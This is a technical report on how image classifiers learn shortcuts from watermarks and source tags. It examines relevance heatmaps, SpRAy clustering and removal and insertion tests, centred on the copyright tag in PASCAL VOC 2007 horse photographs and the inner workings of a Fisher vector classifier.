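# Source tags and watermarks as hidden cues in image classifiers: what relevance attribution found and what removal tests showed

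## Relevance heatmaps, and what it means to say a model uses a watermark

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "horse" or "aeroplane", usually with a score for every label on its list. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match those already given to thousands of photographs. Some of those photographs carry marks unrelated to what they depict. A *watermark* is a visible, often translucent mark placed over an image to show who owns it. A *source tag* is a small printed line that names the photographer, archive or website. If such marks appear mostly on pictures of one class, a classifier can come to depend on them, and researchers have found several that did. In some cases they first noticed the mark in a *heatmap*, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's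 output, and then edited the mark to see whether the output changed.

### How a shortcut passes the test

Developers judge a classifier on a test set, which is made up of images kept out of training. Usually they split one collection at random, so the test images share the training images' peculiarities. If a photographer's credit often appears with horses in the training images, it will often appear with them in the test images too, and a classifier that responds to the credit will label those pictures correctly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found something like this with PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark collection. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, they traced one classifier's "horse" label largely to a source tag in the corner.

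Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of decision rule a *shortcut*. It does well on test images sampled in the same way as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. All three would do equally well on a test set with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned to use location. Random sizes would have exposed a pixel-counting rule in the same way.

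Some shortcuts reflect the world, and others arise from how people collect pictures. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with bird photographs. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. A watermark is the same kind of accident, so its correlation with the label may vanish when the pictures come from somewhere else. According to the survey, training favours such cues because the objective rewards only correct labels, and models tend to rely on cues that are easy to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. A printed tag, for example, varies much less between pictures than a horse does.

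A dataset can also leave traces that people can't see. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, prepared mammograms from three datasets in the same way, including cropping to the breast and blanking out the background with its labels and markers. A simple classifier on top of a fixed network could still identify the dataset almost without error, with an AUROC of 0.9998. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained a cancer-screening model on one dataset and added only abnormal cases from the other two, its AUROC on the first dataset fell from 0.737 to 0.620. They think the added images drew the model towards detecting origin instead of disease. That is plausible, but the experiment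 shows only that the cue was available to the screening model, and the added cases also differed medically from the original ones.

Such signatures do not always lie in fine pixel detail. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that networks could still tell which dataset an image came from when both the training and validation images were blurred, had noise added or were reduced in resolution.

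Much of the research on heatmaps calls reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to the questioner, who bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and unintentionally jerked their head upward when the count was right.

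### How layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap

*Relevance attribution* methods split a classifier's output score for one image into contributions from its pixels or regions. The most important one for this report is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

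A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In normal operation each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and passes a function of the sum to the layer above, until the last layer yields the score. LRP runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the score, treats it as the relevance of the output unit, and passes it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. At each step a unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Write z_ij for the contribution of lower unit i to upper unit j (in the simplest case, the value of i times the weight on the connection) and R_j for the relevance of j. The rule is then:

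R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i z_ij ) R_j

The fraction is i's share of the total input to j. The outer sum adds up the relevance that i receives from all the units it feeds.

Suppose a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. Their shares are three quarters and one quarter, so the unit passes back 1.5 and 0.5. If the second input had contributed −1 instead, the total would be 2 and the unit would pass back 3 and −1, which marks the second input as evidence against the label. Either way the amounts add up to 2 again. This is the *conservation property*. Since it holds at every unit, it holds for the network as a whole, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score:

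Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Here p indexes the pixels and f(x) is the output for image x. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that relevance can also be summed over regions, so a researcher can state how much of the score for "horse" is attributed to the corner with the tag.

In practice, conservation is only approximate. Most units add a constant, the bias, to their sum, and if the denominator includes it, the bias absorbs some relevance. With a bias of 1, the unit in the first example would pass back 1.2 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 would not reach any pixel. Another problem arises when contributions nearly cancel. For example, 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the rule returns 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues prevent this by adding a small stabilising term to the denominator, which loses a little more relevance.

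Conservation also doesn't guarantee that a decomposition is unique or meaningful, as Bach and colleagues state explicitly. They give a formula that satisfies conservation but assigns every input the same sign as the final score, as though no pixel ever counted against the label. The proportional rule is a sensible choice, but another rule from the same family can produce a different heatmap for the same image and model.

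### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are and how much they mattered, but not which of their properties mattered. A source tag has a position, a brightness, a colour, edges at a certain spacing, and words, all in the same pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the problem with an image of a woodpecker, the northern flicker. The heatmap highlights the black eye and red stripe on the bird's head, but doesn't show whether colour, shape or both led to the label. Heatmaps are even less informative about properties of the whole image. The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that general attributes such as colour or image quality have no particular pixels to highlight, and that participants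 who saw heatmaps shifted their attention towards features that can be highlighted.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) states that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view", which need not match human intuition. Relevance away from the depicted object is therefore no sign that the method has failed, and heatmaps are useful for finding source tags because they represent the classifier's view.

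The amount of relevance is also easy to misread. LRP divides up the score the network produced, and an input's share does not predict how that score would change if the input were edited. For example, suppose a unit's output cannot exceed 1 and its two inputs contribute 1 each. If the unit has relevance 1, LRP gives half to each input, but deleting either input leaves the output at 1.

People also find heatmaps hard to read. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing. With Grad-CAM, another attribution method, they recognised a real influence in 75% of cases but correctly ruled one out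 in only 53%. The researchers' own method, which adds example images to the heatmaps, did better (89% and 73%), though with every method people were better at spotting an influence than at ruling one out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) also question whether heatmaps follow what a model has learned or mainly the conspicuous edges in an image.

A model uses a watermark if its output would have been different with a different mark or none. A heatmap can suggest where to look for such a dependence, but establishing it requires changing the image or the model.

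### The object hypothesis and the pattern hypothesis

Even when the dependence is certain, "watermark" may be the wrong name for what the model depends on. Under the *object hypothesis*, the model responds to what people would call a watermark, even when its wording, style and place change. Under the *pattern hypothesis*, it responds to local image statistics that the mark happens to have, such as stroke density, edges, brightness or position. A real model can fall anywhere between the two.

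Changing the tag can help distinguish the hypotheses. If a researcher rewords it, the response should survive under the object hypothesis, but it could also survive under the pattern hypothesis if the new words are in the same small type, because the strokes are much the same. Changing the lettering, say from thin print to thick handwriting, is more informative. Moving the tag to another corner is a good test of dependence on position, but it reveals little about a model that responds to thin strokes anywhere. The best test is to replace the tag with strokes of the same thickness, contrast and spacing that are not writing. If the response persists, the model did not need a watermark, or even letters, to produce it.

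Achtibat and colleagues found a case between the two ends. They examined VGG-16, a standard network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, using a picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The most relevant filters at the watermark (a filter is a group of units that respond to the same feature at different places in an image) responded roughly to white strokes. In the images where these filters mattered most to a prediction, the relevant features were mainly white strokes in written characters. One filter is better described as detecting thin white strokes, most often in lettering, than as detecting watermarks. It helped the network label whistles, mops, screws and can openers whose photographs carried similar lettering, some of it hard to see with the naked eye, but it also contributed to the label "puma" through the animal's whiskers and to "spider web" through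 the web.

### Removal, insertion and variation tests

A *removal test* edits the suspected cue out of an image and measures the change in the classifier's output. An *insertion test* adds the cue to an image of something else. A *variation test* keeps the cue but changes one of its properties, such as its script, position, opacity or sharpness. Pfungst ran all three tests on the horse, and his results illustrate what each can establish.

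To remove the visual cue, he fitted the horse with large blinders. The horse got 2 of 35 answers right when it could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 right when it could. It wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from wearing them cannot explain the difference. Similarly, if the score for "horse" drops after someone deletes the tag, the deleted pixels mattered to that output, as long as the deletion did not otherwise damage the image. The drop does not show which property of those pixels mattered. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the tag or may have had enough other evidence without it.

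One can also change the model instead of the image. Achtibat and colleagues switched off, one after another, the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark on the safe, and concluded that the filters contributed to the prediction but did not determine it. This test does not isolate the watermark's effect, however, because at least one of those filters is also legitimately used to detect whiskers and webs.

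Pfungst tested insertion by giving the signals deliberately. When he lowered his head slightly, the horse started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not it had been asked a question. When asked to add 3 and 4, it tapped 14 times if he held still until then. An insertion test on a classifier can likewise show that a cue is enough to shift the output when the usual object is absent, as when adding a source tag to a photograph of a car changes the label to "horse". Clark and colleagues trained models to tell cats from dogs on pictures without watermarks, so the models could not have learned to associate a watermark with either animal. Their AUROC still fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried one. A general loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and a consistent shift towards the class that the watermark accompanied in training is much stronger evidence.

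Varying the cue tests the object and pattern hypotheses. Pfungst found that Clever Hans stopped tapping when the questioner raised his head, but also when he raised an elbow or a placard that hid his face. Sideways head movements had no effect. The signal was therefore an upward movement, which "the questioner's head" described only approximately. Varying a watermark can narrow down the property a model uses in the same way, as long as each edit changes one thing. Moving a tag from grass to sky does not meet this condition, because it changes the tag's contrast as well as its position.

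All of these edits can leave traces. A grey rectangle over a tag has four sharp edges, and a patch of copied grass repeats a texture. A pasted tag may carry a faint border or compression noise from its old image. Even a clean edit can produce a picture unlike anything in the training set, and this unfamiliarity may affect the classifier's output. If the pattern hypothesis is right, a careless edit can also hide the effect, because a model that responds to edges in the lower left corner may respond just as strongly to the edges of the patch that covers the tag. As Pfungst did with the blinders, a researcher can address this by keeping the disturbance and varying only the cue. For example, they can put the same patch on a corner that never had a tag, or paste in a blank strip of the same size, and compare the results.

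## The copyright tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in which people have marked 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to television monitors. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, who ran an annual competition based on such collections, took the photographs from Flickr. In the classification task, a program has to decide for each kind of object whether a photograph contains at least one. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag along the bottom, often in the left corner, and a standard classifier learned to treat this tag as a sign of a horse. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for almost a decade before anyone reported this.

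### Two classifiers with similar scores

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues made the discovery in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) while comparing an older kind of classifier with a newer one. The older kind was a Fisher vector classifier, which pools statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear decision rule. The newer one was a deep neural network. They trained the Fisher vector classifier on the VOC 2007 training photographs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on VOC 2012, a later collection with the same 20 classes. They tested both on the VOC 2007 test photographs.

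The competition measures performance by *average precision*. To compute it for horses, one ranks all the test photographs by their "horse" score, highest first. For each photograph that contains a horse, one then calculates what fraction of the photographs up to and including that one contain a horse. Average precision is roughly the average of these fractions. It is 100% if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one.

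On "horse" the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% and the network 81.60%. The two were much further apart on most other classes. On "sheep", for example, the network led by 74.04% to 49.58%, and over all 20 classes it averaged 72.12% against 59.99%. (The 2016 paper gives the Fisher vector average as 55.99%, but this must be a misprint, because the class scores in the same table average 59.99%. That is also the figure in the preprint, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) posted under the same title when Lapuschkin still published as Sebastian Bach.)

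These scores alone gave no reason to suspect a problem with the horse class. It was the Fisher vector classifier's fourth-best class, and the classifier's score on it nearly matched that of a much stronger model.

### A heatmap centred on the corner

Layer-wise relevance propagation did not yet work for Fisher vector classifiers, so Lapuschkin and colleagues extended it. Their version splits the score among the entries of the Fisher vector, passes each entry's relevance back to the image patches that contributed to it, and then spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. Because of this even spreading, the heatmaps can show that a corner mattered but not which strokes or letters in it did. Bach and colleagues report in the preprint that a large stabilising term gave the best heatmaps, so the relevance in the corner is not an exact share of the "horse" score.

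To check whether the heatmaps showed what this classifier relied on, the researchers replaced an image's patch descriptions with random ones, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced the descriptions in random order.

For one horse photograph, the Fisher vector heatmap showed almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, whereas the network's heatmap showed it on the horse. The researchers looked closely at the corner and found the copyright tag. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector heatmap completely but hardly affected the network's heatmap.

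Because one photograph could be a fluke, they also averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of each class, with 47 to 177 images per sample. The Fisher vector average for "horse" again had a large amount of relevance in the bottom-left corner, which makes it unlikely that the first photograph was an isolated case. But averaging exaggerates cues that stay in one place. Horses appear at different positions and sizes, so their relevance spreads over the middle of the picture, while the relevance of a tag adds up in the same few pixels. The average could therefore show a bright corner even if only a fifth of the photographs contributed to it.

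Another measure in the same paper gives a more moderate picture. The photographs come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn tightly around each object, and the researchers used them to compare the relevance inside and outside the box:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

Only pixels with positive relevance count. A value above 1 means that pixels outside the box received more relevance on average than pixels inside it. The following values come from the papers by Lapuschkin and colleagues.

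| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, network | μ, Fisher vector | μ, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |

By this measure, "boat" stands out. The Fisher vector heatmaps for boats fall mostly on the water, and in a later test the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". "Horse" is unremarkable, as seven of the 20 classes score higher. On average, a pixel inside the horse's box (which may also contain a rider or part of a hurdle) received two and a half times as much relevance as one outside it. This is consistent with the heatmap of the first photograph, because the average would also be 0.40 if μ were 1.2 for the tagged fifth of the photographs and 0.2 for the rest. But the corner did not dominate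 the class as a whole, and a researcher relying on this ratio would probably have missed the tag.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

People found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow with thousands of photographs. In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts a model's heatmaps into groups so that a person need only look at a few from each. They applied it to the test photographs of one class at a time.

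The method first computes a heatmap for every photograph of the class. It then shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that all the heatmaps have the same shape and are faster to compare. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 led to similar results.

The third step turns the heatmaps into a network of neighbours. Each heatmap gets a link to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of photographs, or about 5 or 6 for a few hundred. Write w_ij = 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't, and collect these values in a matrix W. Let D be the matrix with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *graph Laplacian* is

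L = D − W

It is useful because of what happens when one assigns a number v_i to every heatmap and computes

vᵀLv = Σ (v_i − v_j)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. The result is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If all the heatmaps hang together, this forces them all to have the same one. If they fall into two groups without a link between them, the first group can have one number and the second another, and the sum is still zero. Each separate group adds a further independent way of reaching zero, and each of these corresponds to an eigenvalue of L that equals zero. Counting the zero eigenvalues therefore counts the groups.

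If four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Adding a single link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second eigenvalue is still small because the pairs are only loosely connected. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the fourth step is to look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an *eigengap*. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group. In their analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of photographs.

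The researchers found clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" heatmaps. For the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true when they clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps. The tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on how similar two photographs are, and the photographs were arranged by colour and scenery. When the researchers ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, "horse" had the lowest value for the Fisher vector classifier, so it would have been the first class to inspect.

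Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret the four groups as four strategies for recognising a horse:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- a source tag in a landscape-format photograph
- wooden hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

The photographs in both tag groups came from the same horse-themed online image repository.

Calling these groups "strategies" overstates what they show, because SpRAy compares where relevance falls and can split one cue into two groups if the cue appears in two places. The tag probably has two groups because it takes up a larger part of the width in a portrait photograph than in a landscape one, and so fills different cells once both have the same grid. Comparing locations also can't determine which property of the tag the classifier responded to. The researchers write that the summary arises "without any human interaction",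 but a person still had to look at the groups and recognise what they had in common.

The horse result is also a fairly easy test of the method. The researchers already knew about the tag, whereas SpRAy uncovered an unknown shortcut in the network's "aeroplane" class. The tag is also nearly ideal for this kind of analysis because it sits in almost the same place in a fifth of the photographs. SpRAy did less well in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which used it to find groups of training images with and without a misleading cue. Delzer and Bender report that it performed poorly when the features were complex or one of the groups was very small.

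### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The 2019 paper also contains the main removal and insertion tests. In the supplement, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe two tagged horse photographs that the Fisher vector classifier labelled correctly. After they edited out the tag, the classifier no longer detected a horse in either. The network's output for the first photograph stayed practically the same.

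The first photograph appears to be the one from 2016, but the descriptions of its heatmap differ. In 2016 the researchers wrote that removing the tag completely changed the heatmap, and in 2019 they wrote that the relevance in the corner vanished while the rest remained unchanged. Both descriptions can be true if almost all the relevance was in the corner, since losing it would make the heatmap look very different even if the other values stayed the same. The later description is more informative because it suggests that the classifier did not switch to other evidence when the tag was gone. The evidence in the rest of the picture was too weak to reach the threshold for "horse".

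The insertion test used a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier did not detect a horse in it until the copyright tag was added.

In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this as the prediction changing from "car" to "horse". However, the Fisher vector classifier consists of 20 separate detectors, one for each class, so it can detect both a car and a horse in the same photograph. In the supplement, they report only that the horse detector's decision changed. The car detector's decision may have changed too, or "horse" may have received the higher score.

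The meadow could also have contributed. Many horses stand on grass, and the 2016 heatmaps show that this classifier counted grass as evidence for sheep. If it also counted grass as evidence for horses, the picture may have been close to the threshold before the tag was added. The tag still made the difference, since the meadow was there both times, but the comparison doesn't show that adding the tag to a picture of a car in a garage would make the classifier label it a horse. The researchers give no scores in the text that would show how close the decision was.

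Even with these reservations, the edits show that the classifier's output depended on the contents of the corner. They moved the output in opposite directions, as expected if the classifier had learned to associate the tag with horses. This case is therefore less vulnerable to Clark and colleagues' objection that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not a model has learned to use them.

The weakness of the edits is that so few are reported. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that cutting the tag out of "horse images" significantly weakened the classifier's decision, but neither the papers nor the supplements' accounts of the horse experiments give a figure for all the tagged photographs. The researchers could easily have obtained one by removing the tag from every tagged test photograph and counting how many horses the classifier then missed. They also don't describe a control in which they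 put a different mark, or a blank strip, in the same corner.

### Recall with and without the tag

The supplement of the 2019 paper contains the closest thing to a result for the whole class. Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse photographs in the test set by whether they had the tag, and measured each classifier's *recall*, the fraction of horses it detected, in both groups. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher among the tagged photographs, while the network's was about the same in both groups. The researchers give the values only in a chart.

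This comparison covers many more photographs than the edits do, but nobody changed the photographs, so the two groups may differ in more than the tag. The tagged ones come from a single repository for horse pictures, whose photographers may well have preferred large, well-lit horses in full view. Such horses would be easier to detect even without a tag.

The network's results partly address this concern. If the tagged horses were easier to classify in general, the network should also have done better on them, and it hardly did. This doesn't settle the matter, because different features make an image easy for each model to classify. For example, a plain background or the texture of a well-groomed coat might help a classifier based on small patches more than a network that responds to the animal's outline.

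The Fisher vector classifier and the network both had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed relevance on the hurdles only for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's relevance was on the horses and the riders' knees. It probably did well on hurdle photographs because of how the horses looked in them. Photographers often take pictures of jumping horses from the front, which makes the horses look tall and narrow, and the network detected every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest bounding boxes. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that comparing recall on photographs with and without a cue can confirm a cue that one already suspects but is not a reliable way to find one, since the comparison may measure the effect of something else that tends to appear with the cue.

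The edits isolate the tag's effect, but only in a few pictures. The recall comparison covers the whole horse class but doesn't separate the tag's effect from other influences. The heatmaps connect the two by showing relevance in the same corner across many photographs. Together, the three kinds of evidence make it very likely that the classifier used the tag in a substantial number of photographs, but they don't establish how many of those horses it would have missed without the tag.

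### How much of the horse score could come from the tag

In the 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the Fisher vector classifier overfitted the dataset by "relying mainly" on the source tag. This is a fair description for the tagged photographs, but it can't be right for the whole class, because four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag.

A classifier that recognised the tag perfectly but used no other cue would rank all the tagged horses first and the other photographs below them in random order. If one photograph in 20 contains a horse and a fifth of those have the tag, its average precision would be roughly 30%. The Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45%, so it must have recognised most of the untagged horses by other cues.

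According to the supplement, many of the untagged photographs were taken at riding competitions, and the classifier sometimes relied on the hurdles instead of the horse. Hurdles, unlike the tag, have a real connection with horses, but a classifier that depends on them will have trouble with a horse in a field. The researchers expect that it would probably fail on horses outside the benchmark. They did not test this, and its performance on the untagged photographs suggests that it would not fail completely on pictures similar to those in the collection.

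The same kind of calculation gives a rough upper limit on the tag's contribution. If the classifier ranked every tagged horse near the top, and all of them would drop to the bottom without their tags, its average precision would fall by a little over 20 percentage points, to somewhat below 60%. The true effect is probably smaller, since a tagged photograph also contains a horse and often a rider, which would keep some of them higher up. Even half that drop would be large in this comparison, because the Fisher vector classifier was 12 points behind the network on average but only about one point behind on "horse". The tag may explain much of why the gap on "horse" was so small, even though it explains only a minority of the score.

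The small gap could have other causes. The two models were almost level on "sofa", and the Fisher vector classifier was slightly ahead on "chair", though nobody has reported a tag on the furniture photographs. The researchers note that pieces of furniture often appear together in cluttered rooms, which made the classes hard for both models to tell apart. Near-equal scores therefore do not by themselves indicate a shortcut. In the 2019 supplement, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two models class by class on average precision alone, and the classes that stood out were "bird", "dog" and "sheep", where the network was better.

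### Whether the deep network had seen the tag

The network ignored the tag, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed partly to the network's architecture in 2016. They argued that the Fisher vector classifier compensates for its lack of depth by using an object's context, while deep networks trained on many tasks favour combinations of natural image features over "lower-level features such as copyright text". The experiment alone can't support this conclusion because the two models differed in much more than depth.

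The Fisher vector classifier was trained on VOC 2007, where a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, while the network was fine-tuned on VOC 2012, which has about 11,500 training photographs. Everingham and colleagues released a new dataset every year, so the pictures from the horse repository may not have been in both. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the frequency of the tag only for VOC 2007. If the tag was rare or absent in VOC 2012, the network had little or no opportunity to learn to associate it with horses, and a Fisher vector classifier trained on VOC 2012 might have ignored it too.

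The network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes the classes "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). It therefore already had features for recognising horse-like animals when fine-tuning began, while the Fisher vector classifier had to learn about horses from a much smaller collection. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave this as a reason for the difference. They also noted that the Fisher vector classifier divides an image into regions, which makes it easier to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. Their later explanation depends much more on training history than the one from 2016.

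A more mundane difference is that the network received less of the tag. The Fisher vector classifier received photographs of up to 480 pixels on the longer side. For the network, the researchers reduced the longer side to 256 pixels, padded the picture to a square, and used only the central 227 by 227 pixels. Small print therefore reached the network at little more than half the size. The crop also removed about 6% of the longer side at each end, including a strip along the bottom of portrait photographs, where the tag is, and a strip along the left edge of landscape photographs. The network may have received only part of the tag, or none of it, in some of the test photographs. If so, editing it out could hardly have changed the output. In 2016, the researchers similarly suggested that the network did not use the texture of sheep's wool because it was hard to detect at low resolution.

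Later studies trained other networks on VOC 2007 itself and did find relevance on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained the network VGG-16 and computed a range of heatmaps for a horse photograph to see which parts were uncertain. The tag in the bottom-left corner had high relevance even in the fifth-percentile heatmap, which keeps only relevance that nearly all the heatmaps in the range agree on. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the experiment with a related method and found high-certainty relevance on the tag in one photograph and on the rider in another. The classifier in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) also focused on the tag until the researchers retrained it with human feedback about the tag's location.

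These results suggest that depth does not keep a network from learning the tag when its training photographs contain it. But they are based only on heatmaps, so Clark and colleagues' objection fully applies. A convincing comparison would train both kinds of model on the same photographs at the same resolution, once with the tags and once without, and then remove the tag from every tagged horse photograph in the test set.

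## What the horse classifier could detect in the tag

Editing the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's output but did not show which property of the tag mattered. The classifier's design narrows the possibilities, because it processes a photograph in fixed steps and any property that a step discards can't affect the score.

### From letters to edge directions

The version of the classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues used first scales the photograph so that neither side exceeds 480 pixels, and converts it to greyscale. It therefore cannot distinguish a red tag from an otherwise identical grey tag of the same brightness.

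The classifier then describes small, overlapping square patches of the photograph with *SIFT descriptors*, which are histograms of edge directions. It divides each patch into a 4 by 4 grid of bins and, in each bin, adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch. The bins are 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels wide, so the patches are 16, 24, 32 or 40 pixels wide.

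Accounts of the spacing between patches differ, but with either spacing, each letter of the tag falls into many patches. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the spacing as 4 to 10 pixels, depending on the patch size. They built the classifier with a toolkit from Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011), whose paper *The devil is in the details* places patches of every size 3 pixels apart for this kind of model. The 3-pixel spacing is more plausible, because the classifier computed about 69,000 descriptors per test photograph on average. A photograph of 480 by 360 pixels would yield only about 20,000 at the wider spacing.

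If the letters are 10 pixels high and 7 pixels wide, the smallest patches hold about two letters and the largest five or six. Each patch's descriptor records many short edges close together, mostly vertical or horizontal, and roughly where they are in the patch. It doesn't record which letters the edges form, although different letters usually produce somewhat different numbers.

Even the difference between white and black lettering nearly disappears if the strokes are thin. Brightness rises at one edge of a stroke and falls at the other. If both edges lie in the same bin, a white stroke on a dark background adds almost the same amounts to that bin as a dark stroke on a white background.

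Overall contrast has a limited effect too, because SIFT rescales the 128 numbers of each patch to a standard length. On a plain background, a faint tag produces much the same descriptors as a bold one. But the toolkit drops patches with very little contrast (about 5% of patches in the PASCAL photographs), so a tag can still be too faint to detect. On grass, the edges of the blades enter the same histograms and can outweigh those of faint lettering.

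### From patches to a Fisher vector

Principal component analysis then compresses each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80, keeping the combinations that vary most between patches. The classifier compares the result with 256 typical edge patterns, which are the components of a *Gaussian mixture model*, a statistical description of the patches in the training photographs. Each component k has a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k for each of the 80 numbers. The model is fitted without the labels, so it may not have a component that corresponds to lettering.

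A patch can belong partly to several components. Write γ_k(l) for the degree to which the patch with descriptor l belongs to component k, and t for its distance from the component's mean, measured in units of the spread:

t = (l − μ_k) / σ_k

For each component, the classifier averages two quantities over all the patches in an area of the photograph, leaving aside constant factors:

γ_k(l) · t and γ_k(l) · (t² − 1)

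The first shows in which direction the patches differ from the typical pattern, and the second shows whether they vary more or less than usual. Both consist of 80 numbers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin and colleagues add one more number per component for how many patches belong to it. The *Fisher vector* of one area therefore has

(1 + 2 × 80) × 256 = 41,216

entries. The classifier computes one for each of eight areas, which makes 329,728 entries in all. (The formula that Chatfield and colleagues give for their toolkit omits the extra number and leads to 327,680.)

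Averaging discards the order of the patches. Swapping two words in the tag would change only the patches that overlap the boundaries between words, so the averages would stay almost the same. Shuffling letters would have a larger effect, because a patch usually contains several neighbouring letters. No step combines patches into words, so the classifier has no representation of what the tag means and could respond to "copyright" only through the edges of its letters.

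The Fisher vector averages over thousands of patches, but a small tag can still leave a noticeable trace in it if the lettering belongs to components that are rare in the rest of the photograph. This is because the classifier replaces each entry of the vector with its square root (keeping the sign), which makes small entries count for more. An entry that is 1% as large as another becomes 10% as large.

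### Separate weights for the corner

The eight areas are the whole photograph, three horizontal stripes and four quadrants. A tag in the bottom-left corner contributes to three of them: the whole photograph, the bottom stripe and the bottom-left quadrant. If it accounts for 2% of all patches, it accounts for about 6% of those in the stripe and 8% in the quadrant. The toolkit also scales the vectors of all the areas to the same length before joining them, so a quadrant has as much influence as the whole photograph.

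The final step is a linear rule. For each class, the classifier multiplies every entry x_d of the joined vector by a learned weight w_d and adds a constant b:

f(x) = b + Σ_d w_d x_d

The classifier detects a horse if the result is high enough. Each area of the image has its own entries and therefore its own weights, so the same edge pattern can count for "horse" in one corner and against it in another.

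Averaging over separate areas of the photograph favours a cue that stays in one place. Lettering also appears on buses, shop signs and screens, so if the classifier had only averages over the whole photograph, a large weight on fine strokes would raise the "horse" score of those pictures too, and training would keep the weight down. Fine strokes in the bottom-left quadrant are probably much rarer in pictures without horses, so training can give them a large weight there without raising the score of many such pictures. The separate areas help less in detecting the horse itself, because it may stand anywhere and often extends over several of them.

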